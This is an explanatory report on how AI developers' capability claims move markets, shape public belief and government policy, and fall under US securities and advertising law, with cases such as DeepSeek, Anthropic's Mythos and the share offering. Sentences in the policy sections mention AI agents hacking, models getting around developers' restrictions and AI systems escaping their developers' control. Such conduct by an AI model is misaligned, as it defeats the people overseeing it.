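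A figure of about $5.6 million alarmed investors. DeepSeek had published it a month earlier in a paper on V3, the model from which it built R1, and calculated it by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek said in the paper that the figure covered only the official training of V3 and excluded earlier research and experiments. The research firm SemiAnalysis soon estimated that DeepSeek had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. Both numbers could be right, because the SemiAnalysis estimate covers equipment used for years of work rather than a single training run.

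The $5.6 million claim was therefore accurate about something narrower than many people assumed, much like Meta's description of its "experimental" Llama 4. The figure covered one training run, so it was not comparable to an American laboratory's entire budget. Even if AI was getting cheaper, that need not have hurt Nvidia, since lower costs might lead people to use more AI and buy more chips.

Investors could sell without being sure of the bad news. By the arithmetic above, we would expect a 17% fall if they saw a 34% chance that Nvidia's future profits would be half as large as they had thought.

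The delay also shows how much an event study's results depend on the dates it covers. A study that measured only the two days after R1's release would have missed the fall. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) therefore measures returns from 24 to 27 January, after outside analyses and figures on R1's popularity had circulated. It compares them with the response to Kimi K3, another Chinese model, in July 2026. That time investors reacted at once, but Nvidia lost only 4.6% over three days. The paper does not adjust either figure for movements in the wider market and warns that other news affected both periods.

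### Studies of many releases

Researchers can reduce the effect of unrelated news on their estimates by averaging over many announcements. A tariff or interest-rate decision may coincide with one model's release, but the effects of such news should roughly cancel out over 30 releases.

In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) studied 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI between April 2024 and March 2026. They sorted American companies by how closely their shares had recently moved with growth in the use of AI models. From the release day to five trading days later, the most exposed fifth of companies outperformed the least exposed fifth by 1.73 percentage points on average. After the researchers adjusted for other known influences on returns, such as company size and recent performance, the difference was 0.93 points and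 no longer significant at the usual 5% level. Releases by smaller developers had less effect.

Government bonds offer another test of how investors react, because their prices do not depend on any one company's profits. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examined 30 releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. The yield on some long-term US bonds, the annual return a buyer can expect, fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average around a release and stayed lower for about six weeks.

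The fall in yields is puzzling. People have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them much richer or think it may kill everyone, so investors should demand higher yields. Andrews and Farboodi discuss several explanations, including the possibility that AI enriches wealthy households that put much of their money into safe bonds, but they cannot tell from their data which is right.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) added open models, which anyone can download, for a total of 47 releases. Yields fell by roughly 0.1 points around the release of closed models and rose by about as much around open ones. With the two groups combined, the effect was close to zero. Investors may expect the two kinds of model to affect the economy differently, or companies may have released them at different points in the market cycle.

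All three studies examine releases, so they cannot separate the effect of a company's claims from that of its product. Yields began to fall before the release dates, and investors may have been responding to early claims and leaks. But some outside experts already had access to the models, so investors may have been learning from those experts.

### The 2026 share offerings

A company about to sell shares has an unusually direct reason to impress investors. Anthropic raised $119.5 billion in total from its November 2026 offering (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*). If a claim had raised the price investors were willing to pay by 1%, Anthropic would have collected about $1.2 billion more for the same shares.

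In early June, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that they had filed preliminary applications for initial public offerings (IPOs), their first sales of shares to the public. At about the same time, they gave stronger warnings about AI that could largely design its own successors. OpenAI predicted such AI by March 2028. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* quoted Gary Marcus, who said their talk of slowing down looked like "pre-IPO marketing". The timing fits his explanation, but it is weak evidence because OpenAI had been calling for an international authority to limit AI since 2023.

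Dario Amodei made the boldest claim on 10 November, nine days before Anthropic's shares began trading. In a video tied to the offering, he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade".

Many doctors and drug developers objected, and Marcus (2026) collected their replies in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*. The medical researcher Eric Topol, who is very optimistic about AI in health care, called the goal impossible. Dave Ricks, CEO of the drug company Eli Lilly, said it was "not likely" because scientists still understand little of biology and must prove in randomized trials on people that each treatment works.

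The trials are the hardest obstacle. One critic wrote that the 20 most recently approved drugs had taken a median of ten years from first human test to approval. At that pace, half of the successful drugs that entered trials on the day of Amodei's video would still be awaiting approval ten years later. To meet his ten-year timeline, most of the cures would already have to be in trials, or the trials would have to become much faster.

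Amodei had answered part of this objection in a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. He argued that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. He also thought trials were slow largely because many drugs barely work, and a small benefit takes a lot of evidence to detect. Researchers would detect the benefit of a highly effective drug sooner. This argument is reasonable for fast-acting drugs but less convincing for Alzheimer's or heart disease, which can take decades to develop.

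The essay's forecast of five to ten years also starts only once powerful AI exists, a condition the quoted sentence omits. Amodei expected models to match Nobel Prize winners between 2027 and 2029, so his reasoning points to a date between 2032 and 2039. "Less than a decade" covers only the earlier part of that range.

Marcus compared Amodei to Elizabeth Holmes, whose company Theranos claimed to run many blood tests on a few drops of blood. A jury convicted Holmes of fraud for misleading investors about what her machines could already do. The comparison misses an important difference, which is that Amodei made a forecast and said "I think". But a forecast can still influence buyers, and they won't be able to check this one until long after the sale.

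Nobody can measure how much the prediction affected Anthropic's value, because the shares had no market price when Amodei made it. Later prices don't help much, because they swung enough to hide the effect of almost any single statement. The shares rose 17% on their first day, then fell about 10% before trading opened on the second as investors worried about the scale of AI spending, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares fall as fears over AI boom dominate* (2026).

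Investors' beliefs about AI now matter well beyond the companies that make capability claims. In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that share prices looked high by some measures and depended on AI delivering the profits investors expected. If those expectations rest partly on unverified claims, a few disappointing results could lower many share prices at once.

### What the public believes

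Executives' claims reach a large audience. A post on X about Amodei's medical prediction had 2.45 million views within two days. It said that he "predicts" the diseases "will be cured in less than 10 years", but left out his "I think". In February 2026 the AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer published an essay on how capable the newest models had become. It reportedly drew more than 80 million views.

View counts don't show whether anyone was persuaded. The most viewed reply that Marcus reproduced was a joke by the virologist Angela Rasmussen about testing for every disease with one drop of blood. It had 265,000 views, about a ninth as many as the original post, but more likes (16,200 against 13,300). Many of those who responded to the prediction were scornful, but Marcus chose the replies, and people who click "like" on X are a poor sample of the public.

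In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults how much confidence they had in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and about six in ten had little or none. The question was about the companies' conduct, not the accuracy of their claims. Someone who distrusts an executive's motives may still believe the technology is as powerful as the executive says, and may be more frightened as a result.

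The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested how news headlines about AI affect people's concerns in three experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, published in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The headlines presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasized its benefits. Those about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks, but not less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Whichever headlines they saw, participants remained more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophic risks.

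Warnings can therefore affect what people think about risk, though the experiments did not measure whether the effect lasted beyond the survey. They also did not test whether a warning is more or less persuasive when it comes from the head of an AI company.

There is even less evidence on how claims affect when people expect general AI to arrive. Andrews and Farboodi used predictions from Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. The median predicted date for general AI moved earlier around some model releases and later around others. People who follow AI closely evidently revise their timelines, but volunteer forecasters may not be typical of the public, and they were responding to releases rather than to claims alone.

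No published experiment appears to have isolated the effect of an AI executive's prediction on when the public expects advanced AI. A researcher could show the same forecast to two randomly assigned groups, attribute it to a chief executive in one and to an independent scientist in the other, and ask both when they expect it to come true. A third group that saw no forecast would show whether either version had any effect. The groups would have to be large. If 40% of people expect human-level AI within ten years, a difference of less than about four percentage points between groups of 1,000 could easily be due to chance.

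## How do company claims enter governments' threat assessments?

Officials often hear a company's claim in a private briefing and act on it before independent testers have published results. The US government warned the country's largest banks about Claude Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, and within two months President Trump signed an order on testing advanced AI. Anthropic's warning hastened that order, but officials had other reasons for it.

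### The first weeks after the announcement

About a week before the announcement, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned technology executives on a call about the security of AI models, according to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), which relied on a CNBC report. Dario Amodei was on the call, along with the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google's parent company.

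Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic's Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026) cites an unnamed Anthropic official who said the company had also told senior government officials what Mythos Preview could do in attack and defense before giving the model to any outside organization. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark later publicly confirmed that the Trump administration knew about the model, according to Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026).

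On Tuesday 7 April, the day of the announcement, Bessent and the Federal Reserve chair, Jerome Powell, met bank chiefs at the Treasury to make sure the banks were protecting their systems against Mythos and similar models. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reports that the two officials arranged the meeting at short notice and invited only banks that regulators consider important to the whole financial system. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on Fox News and said the bankers were already in town that day.

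No independent test of Mythos was public at that point. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) appears to have published the first. Its report is undated, but AISI wrote it after the announcement and before publishing results for GPT-5.5, so it probably appeared later in April.

Some banks and officials had better evidence than the public. JPMorgan was one of Anthropic's launch partners and could use Mythos, though its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, could not attend the meeting. heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout* says other US banks were testing the model that week. According to Axios, by 21 April the National Security Agency (NSA) was using it, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was reportedly testing it. But no public account shows that Bessent or Powell had seen anything beyond Anthropic's own description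 when they called the banks together.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect power plants, banks and water systems, had a briefing from Anthropic but at first no access to the model. It therefore could not test the claim for the utilities that would normally ask it how worried to be. Defense One (2026) reported in June that CISA had received access about a week earlier, at least seven weeks after the announcement, and that the White House had not yet set clear rules for using the model. CISA had also lost more than a third of its staff.

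A month later, Anthropic was still explaining its model to much of the government. It briefed the technology chiefs of federal agencies on 7 and 8 May and members of a House committee in mid-May, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026).

A claim can also become stronger when officials repeat it. On 11 June Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified" systems. An official later gave reporters a milder account, according to SecurityWeek. Mythos had found certain vulnerabilities within hours in a test run by Anthropic and US intelligence agencies, but this did not mean it could exploit them in that time.

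Britain was better prepared to judge Anthropic's claim because it had its own measurements. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, so British officials could see that Mythos was a surprise without relying on Anthropic's claim.

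### Did Mythos change US policy?

On his first day back in office, Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government. By May 2026 his administration was considering similar ideas. On 5 May CAISI announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let it test models before release, and that it had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

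The next day Hassett said companies should release future models only "after they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug", and he named Mythos as the first model of this kind (Goldman, 2026, *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*). That evening the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, backed away from the idea (Bailey, 2026, *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn't Ready*).

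Trump had planned to sign an executive order on AI cyber threats on 21 May but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects". His former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders had reportedly called him to object (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Trump signed a weaker version on 2 June. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that Sacks dropped his opposition once the government review period had shrunk from 90 days to 30.

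Hassett's remark and the order of events suggest that Mythos caused this change of policy, but there is also evidence of earlier plans. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* cites two people who said in early May that the White House was discussing a framework in which the Pentagon would lead safety tests of AI used by federal, state and local governments. One of them said the work had begun before the release of Mythos. That timing comes from a single anonymous source, and the plan covers AI that governments use, while the June order covers models that developers have not yet released to anyone.

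Bessent also had warnings from banks that advanced AI could disable the Federal Reserve's payment systems, according to Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries*. One of these systems, Fedwire, carried more than $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, and private alternatives could not handle all of its transactions. Banks, the Treasury and the Fed had been working on backup methods for years, and Mythos made that work more urgent. Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026), in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy*, reported that Bessent thought the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was responding to Mythos too slowly.

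Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, adds other causes, including AI models that got around their developers' restrictions and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. CAISI also had earlier work to draw on, since it had already completed more than 40 evaluations. The call with executives a week before the announcement looks like further evidence of earlier concern, but Anthropic may have briefed officials by then.

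Mythos therefore probably made the order more urgent and wider in scope, but did not create the idea of government testing. Anthropic's claim alone is a better explanation for the April bank meeting than for the June order. By June, officials no longer had to rely on the company, because the NSA had used the model for weeks and AISI had published its results.

The government may have acted even faster on another company's claim. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Brennan Center reports that the department apparently did so because another company had warned of a loophole in the models' safeguards. The testing process that the June order called for did not exist yet. If the company that gave the warning was a competitor, it stood to gain from the restriction, so officials have good reason to test such claims themselves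 before acting.

### What the June order made secret

Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs three agencies to create a "classified benchmarking process" for the hacking abilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify. Officials may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not require them to tell the public anything. News reports described the order more broadly, saying that it made the government's AI evaluations classified.

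Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order says it does not authorize a mandatory license. It also does not classify tests of other abilities or forbid CAISI from publishing.

That restriction came separately. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented the order. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible. He argued in *CAISI Letter* (2026) that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI had shown the public how Chinese models compare with American ones.

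The pause was partial, since CAISI and AISI published a joint test of the Chinese model Kimi K3 on 23 July. But by November, CAISI had stopped publishing its research, had no permanent director and was informally reporting to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

The White House has been just as secretive about the voluntary framework, although the order does not classify it. In August, an official told Axios that the administration would not necessarily share details widely just because they were not secret (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered or who the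 trusted partners were. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the government released 132 pages of records after the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued. The government later refused to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

When a test is secret, developers cannot train a model on its questions, and attackers cannot learn from its method. Officials with a good secret test may also judge a company's claim more accurately than any outsider.

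The public cannot use a government test result that is kept secret. Suppose a company announces that its model has passed a government review, or that the NSA considers the model powerful enough to count as "covered". Investors and rivals might treat either statement as proof without knowing the score, the threshold or how many other models had reached it. If an official confirmed the statement, they would have to trust the official as well as the company. The government could reduce this problem by publishing scores while keeping the questions secret.

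Selective publication causes a different problem. If CAISI reports only on Chinese models, each report may be accurate, but the public will learn about those models' weaknesses while having to rely on American companies for the strengths of American models.

### How far behind is China?

American executives have often told officials that China is close behind. In March 2025 OpenAI wrote in a submission to the White House science office that the US lead was "not wide and is narrowing". Two months later Sam Altman told a Senate committee that the lead was hard to measure but was "not a huge amount of time", and like OpenAI in its submission, he did not name a test.

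Amodei was more specific in a public essay in January 2025, where he wrote that DeepSeek's V3 model performed about as well as American models seven to ten months older.

These estimates were reasonable when the executives made them, at least for hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind the best closed ones. Anyone can download an open-weight model, while users can reach a closed model only through its developer. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so researchers often use them to estimate how far behind China is. By June 2026 the gap had narrowed to between four and seven months, as OpenAI had said it would.

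Epoch AI published another estimate in October 2026, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In December, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

| Source | Models | Abilities tested | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Open-weight models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
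| AISI | Open-weight models from spring 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | General benchmarks | About 3 months |

Raschka used general scores from Artificial Analysis, so his figure can be correct even if Chinese models are further behind in hacking. The gap also depends on how long the tasks are. AISI found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on short hacking exercises, but only one from nearly seven months earlier on long simulated attacks. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it had fewer simulations. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly overstated the gap.

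Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, thinks open-weight models can look strong on tests but generalize less well to new problems, though he emphasized in *Import AI 465* that the gap was shrinking (Clark, 2026). He has an interest in how people see rival models, but AISI's results support both points.

All of these figures measure past gaps. When AISI says GLM-5.2 was four months behind, it means that a closed model released four months earlier performed about as well, not that GLM's developer will match today's best closed model in four months. GLM-5.2 came out in June and matched closed models from February, but Anthropic had announced the much stronger Mythos Preview in April. Nobody could tell from the four-month figure how long a Chinese model would take to match Mythos Preview.

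The joint test of Kimi K3 by CAISI (2026) and AISI gave an estimate of how far the model trailed American ones on one benchmark, but only a minimum on another. Kimi K3, released in July, completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in AISI's simulated network attack. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had averaged 16, so Kimi was about five months behind on that test. ExploitBench uses a set of 41 Chrome flaws, and its highest level is exploiting a flaw to run any code. The best American models reached that level on an average of 20 flaws, and Kimi reached it on none. Mythos Preview had reached it by April, so Kimi was at least three months behind, but the test could not show how much longer it would take to catch up.

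Kimi may also have learned from an American model. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, of "distilling" an Anthropic model, which means training Kimi on that model's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that the test results support the accusation. The results are weak evidence, because a model built without copying could have had the same weaknesses.

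The claim that China is close behind the United States in AI can support very different requests. In its submission, OpenAI asked the government to protect AI companies from state laws and to let them train on copyrighted work, citing Chinese competition as a reason. Amodei wanted stricter controls on selling advanced chips to China, and arguing that the United States still had a lead worth protecting helped his case. Nvidia was losing sales because of those controls. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Washington in April 2025 that China was right behind the United States, which made the controls look less useful. Raschka and Epoch AI had much less to gain from any particular estimate of the gap, since neither sells a leading model.

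Each measurement leaves out something an official needs to know. American companies have stronger models that they have not released, and Chinese companies may too. Benchmark scores also don't reflect whether a country has enough chips to run a model widely.

### The missile gap

The United States has misjudged a rival in this way before. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested a missile that could reach another continent, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Both achievements were real, but Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated how many missiles his factories were making.

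US intelligence agencies expected Soviet missile production to grow quickly. In a National Intelligence Estimate in December 1957, they predicted up to ten operational prototypes by mid-1959. In another, in August 1958, they said the Soviet Union could have 100 missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. It had about four in 1961.

President Eisenhower doubted that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, partly because U-2 spy planes had found little sign of deployed ones. But the planes had photographed only part of the country, and he kept the flights secret. John F. Kennedy could therefore campaign on the missile gap in 1960 without voters seeing the evidence against it.

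The first film recovered from a Corona spy satellite, in August 1960, covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. By September 1961, after further missions, US intelligence had reduced its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. In October, a senior defense official told the public that the United States was far ahead.

By then Kennedy had asked Congress for money to build missile submarines faster and to double production capacity for Minuteman missiles. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen. Fear of a missile gap was only one reason for this buildup, and correcting the error did not reverse it.

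Eisenhower's secrecy resembles the classified testing of AI, since in both cases officials may know that a public claim is wrong but be unable or unwilling to prove it. The comparison is otherwise poor. Satellites could count launch sites, but they can't photograph what an AI model can do. Americans can, however, download and test China's open-weight models, which they could never do with a Soviet missile. The Soviet Union also needed years to turn one working missile into hundreds, while a company with the chips to run a finished model can copy it almost immediately.

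Another difference is that Khrushchev was boasting about his own country, while many of the claims about China's AI come from American companies. In this respect the companies are more like the US Air Force of the 1950s, which made some of the highest estimates of Soviet missiles and wanted more missiles and bombers of its own.

### When officials discount too much

Officials can also be wrong to dismiss a claim because the people making it stand to gain. On 14 September 2026 Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. No test can yet show whether those fears are justified, which gave him reason to doubt them but does not make them false. The hacking by OpenAI's agents, disclosed in July, was already strong evidence of less extreme dangers.

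Trump's remark also poorly reflected what his government was doing. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), his officials had finished their framework for testing advanced models six weeks earlier, but the White House still had not published it.

His public position soon changed. On 29 September he signed a voluntary safety accord with AI companies, and on 4 October he announced a task force on AI. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. But according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders on 19 November that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", though he also said AI's "bad elements" needed careful management.

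It is unclear whether evidence changed the president's mind. ABC News notes that the September accord followed alarming reports of AI systems escaping their developers' control. But public anxiety was also growing before the November elections, which would have given any president a reason to sound more concerned.

### Acting before there is proof

Whether officials should wait for proof depends on how much protection they would lose by waiting. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance that a threat is real, and that responding now would prevent $500 million of damage if it is. The response costs $100 million whether or not the threat is real. Responding now prevents $150 million of damage on average, for a net benefit of $50 million.

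Suppose that a reliable test will take a month. If waiting reduces the damage officials can prevent by 10%, to $450 million, subtracting the $100 million cost of acting leaves $350 million. Waiting is then worth 30% of that, or $105 million, compared with $50 million for acting immediately. Officials should wait, because they will probably avoid paying for a false alarm. If waiting reduces the preventable damage by 60%, to $200 million, it is worth only $30 million, so they should act immediately. With these invented numbers, the two choices are equal when waiting reduces the preventable damage by about 47%.

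Officials can usually take a limited step instead of acting fully or not at all. Meeting the bank chiefs on 7 April took little effort, and many of them were already in Washington. If Anthropic had exaggerated, the banks would have lost some time and repaired flaws that other attackers could have used. Waiting for AISI's report would have saved little time or effort.

The Commerce Department's order in June did much more harm if the warning behind it was wrong. It took a product away from paying customers, and two weeks later Anthropic was still negotiating to bring its models back online. A short restriction that expired unless a government test confirmed the danger would have limited that harm. The missile buildup was even harder to undo, because the United States had already committed to building more missiles by the time satellites showed the error.

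## Which laws already apply to a false capability claim?

American law can apply to a false capability claim if the claim states a checkable fact and helps to sell something, such as shares or a subscription. It mostly doesn't apply to vague boasts or honest forecasts. The newer AI laws cover what companies say about danger and safety, and barely apply to claims of being ahead of rivals.

### Claims made to investors

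The most important rule is Rule 10b-5 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It forbids materially false or misleading statements in connection with the purchase or sale of securities. A statement is material if a reasonable investor would consider the matter important. The speaker must also have known the statement was false or been reckless about it, so an executive who repeats a wrong benchmark score in good faith does not break this rule.

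The SEC can sue without showing that anyone believed the claim or lost money. Investors can also sue, but they must prove that the falsehood caused their loss, which is hard when several pieces of news move a share price on the same day. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges for willful violations.

The rule applies to private companies that sell shares, and it covers posts and interviews as well as formal documents. *The First Real Test*, a review of such cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes the SEC's 2021 action against the truck maker Nikola. Nikola's founder had misled investors in tweets, media appearances and a video of a prototype that seemed to be driving but was rolling downhill. Nikola agreed to pay $125 million without admitting or denying the findings.

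A true statement can also break the rule if what it leaves out makes it misleading. Suppose a model solves 20% of problems on one try and 89% within ten. A company that told investors "89%" without mentioning the ten tries would be telling a half-truth. But investors usually could not sue the company just for never mentioning a benchmark on which its model did badly. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate the part of the rule that bars misleading statements.

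Offering documents carry stricter liability. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can recover losses from the company if its registration statement, the document it files before selling shares to the public, contained a material falsehood. They do not have to prove that anyone knew the statement was false. Directors and banks can avoid liability by proving that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company cannot, so it has good reason to keep its boldest claims out of the filing.

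A 1995 law gives forecasts special protection. Investors cannot successfully sue a listed company over a forecast if it came with meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if they cannot prove that the speaker knew it was false. This "safe harbor" does not cover initial public offerings, companies that do not yet file public reports, or suits by the SEC.

Even without the safe harbor, a forecast is hard to challenge in court. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion in an offering document is not false just because it proves wrong. Buyers must show that the speaker did not believe it, or that it misled them about the facts behind it. Suits over offering documents must also begin within three years, so a buyer could not wait to see whether Dario Amodei's prediction of major cures in "less than a decade" came true before suing.

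Finally, courts dismiss claims based on vague praise, which lawyers call puffery, because reasonable investors do not rely on it.

### The AI washing cases

The SEC and federal prosecutors have used these rules mainly against companies whose AI barely existed. The table draws on Quinn Emanuel and, for Delphia's use of data, PLANADVISER's *2 Advisers Fined AI Washing Marketing Violations*.

| Company | Claim | Truth, according to the government | Outcome |
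|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, an investment adviser | It used AI to predict which companies would succeed | It collected data but never applied AI to it | $225,000 penalty in 2024 |
| Kubient, an advertising company | Its AI stopped about 300% more advertising fraud than rival products | It had analyzed no actual data | Former chief executive sentenced to a year and a day in prison |
| Nate, a shopping app | Its AI completed purchases "without human intervention" | Contractors placed the orders, and the automation rate was "effectively zero" | Founder charged in 2025 and pleaded not guilty |

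Kubient's case shows that the law can apply to a claim of superiority if the claim contains a number. The prison sentence is weaker evidence of how courts treat exaggeration, because prosecutors described the crime as an accounting fraud scheme.

None of these cases resembles a dispute over whether one powerful model is slightly better than another. It is easier to prove that people in a call center did the work than that a company chose flattering test settings knowing this would mislead investors. Courts have also had little chance to define the limits, because companies usually settle. Quinn Emanuel calls the case against Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, the first about AI disclosure to proceed toward trial. It was still at an early stage in June 2026.

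Shareholders filed 7 AI-related class actions in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 16 in 2025, according to Cornerstone Research figures cited by Quinn Emanuel. In June 2025, for example, Apple's shareholders sued over its statements about when a more capable version of Siri would be ready.

Shareholder suits over capability claims can fail because of the legal protection for forecasts. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed one over Tesla's claims about its self-driving software, partly for that reason. Shareholders have had less time to bring such suits against the leading AI laboratories. Anthropic's shares, for instance, began trading only in November 2026.

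### Claims made to customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. Before a company makes an objective claim about a product, it must have a reasonable basis for that claim. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. However, only the FTC can enforce this law, and a first violation often leads to an order to stop rather than a fine.

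The FTC's case against Workado relied on a measured accuracy score. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the FTC alleged that independent testing had found the tool only 53% accurate on general text, barely better than guessing if half the samples were written by people. The FTC said the underlying model had been built to classify academic writing, but Workado marketed it for much more. Workado agreed to stop making accuracy claims without reliable evidence.

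States have similar laws. In September 2024, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarizes hospital records. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which Texas alleged was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain how it calculates such figures. A similar settlement could require a company to disclose how many questions its hallucination rate is based on, which OpenAI did not publish for GPT-6 Astra.

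Competitors can sue for false advertising under the Lanham Act, a federal law, but ordinary customers cannot. A competitor must show that an advertisement contained a false or misleading statement of fact, that the statement was likely to influence buyers, and that it harmed the competitor's business.

In *Pizza Hut v. Papa John's* (2000), a false advertising case under the Lanham Act, a federal appeals court held that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery, or mere boasting, on its own, but became a misleading statement of fact when Papa John's ran it with advertisements comparing specific ingredients. Pizza Hut still lost because it had not proved that the slogan affected what people bought.

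By the same reasoning, "smartest" might support a lawsuit if it appeared above a misleading chart. xAI's chart for Grok 3 compared a score based on 64 answers with an OpenAI model's score based on one answer. That chart would have given OpenAI a better case than Elon Musk's later boast that Grok was smarter than GPT-5. OpenAI would still have needed evidence that the chart influenced customers, and a court might not treat an executive's casual post as advertising.

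### The state suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), they mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe without good grounds when the products were harmful. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also cite an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research as part of what they allege was a false picture of safety.

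The eight suits are not independent assessments of the evidence, because the states share lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages. The states' claims also remain allegations. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and wants policies that apply "to the entire AI industry".

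Capability claims play a smaller part. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states also argue that OpenAI falsely presents ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable". Florida, which sued in June, makes this argument in more detail. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes Sam Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" and OpenAI's statement that its ChatGPT agent significantly outperformed people on realistic data science tasks. It alleges that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as able to carry out complex tasks while knowing that it often gave inaccurate information.

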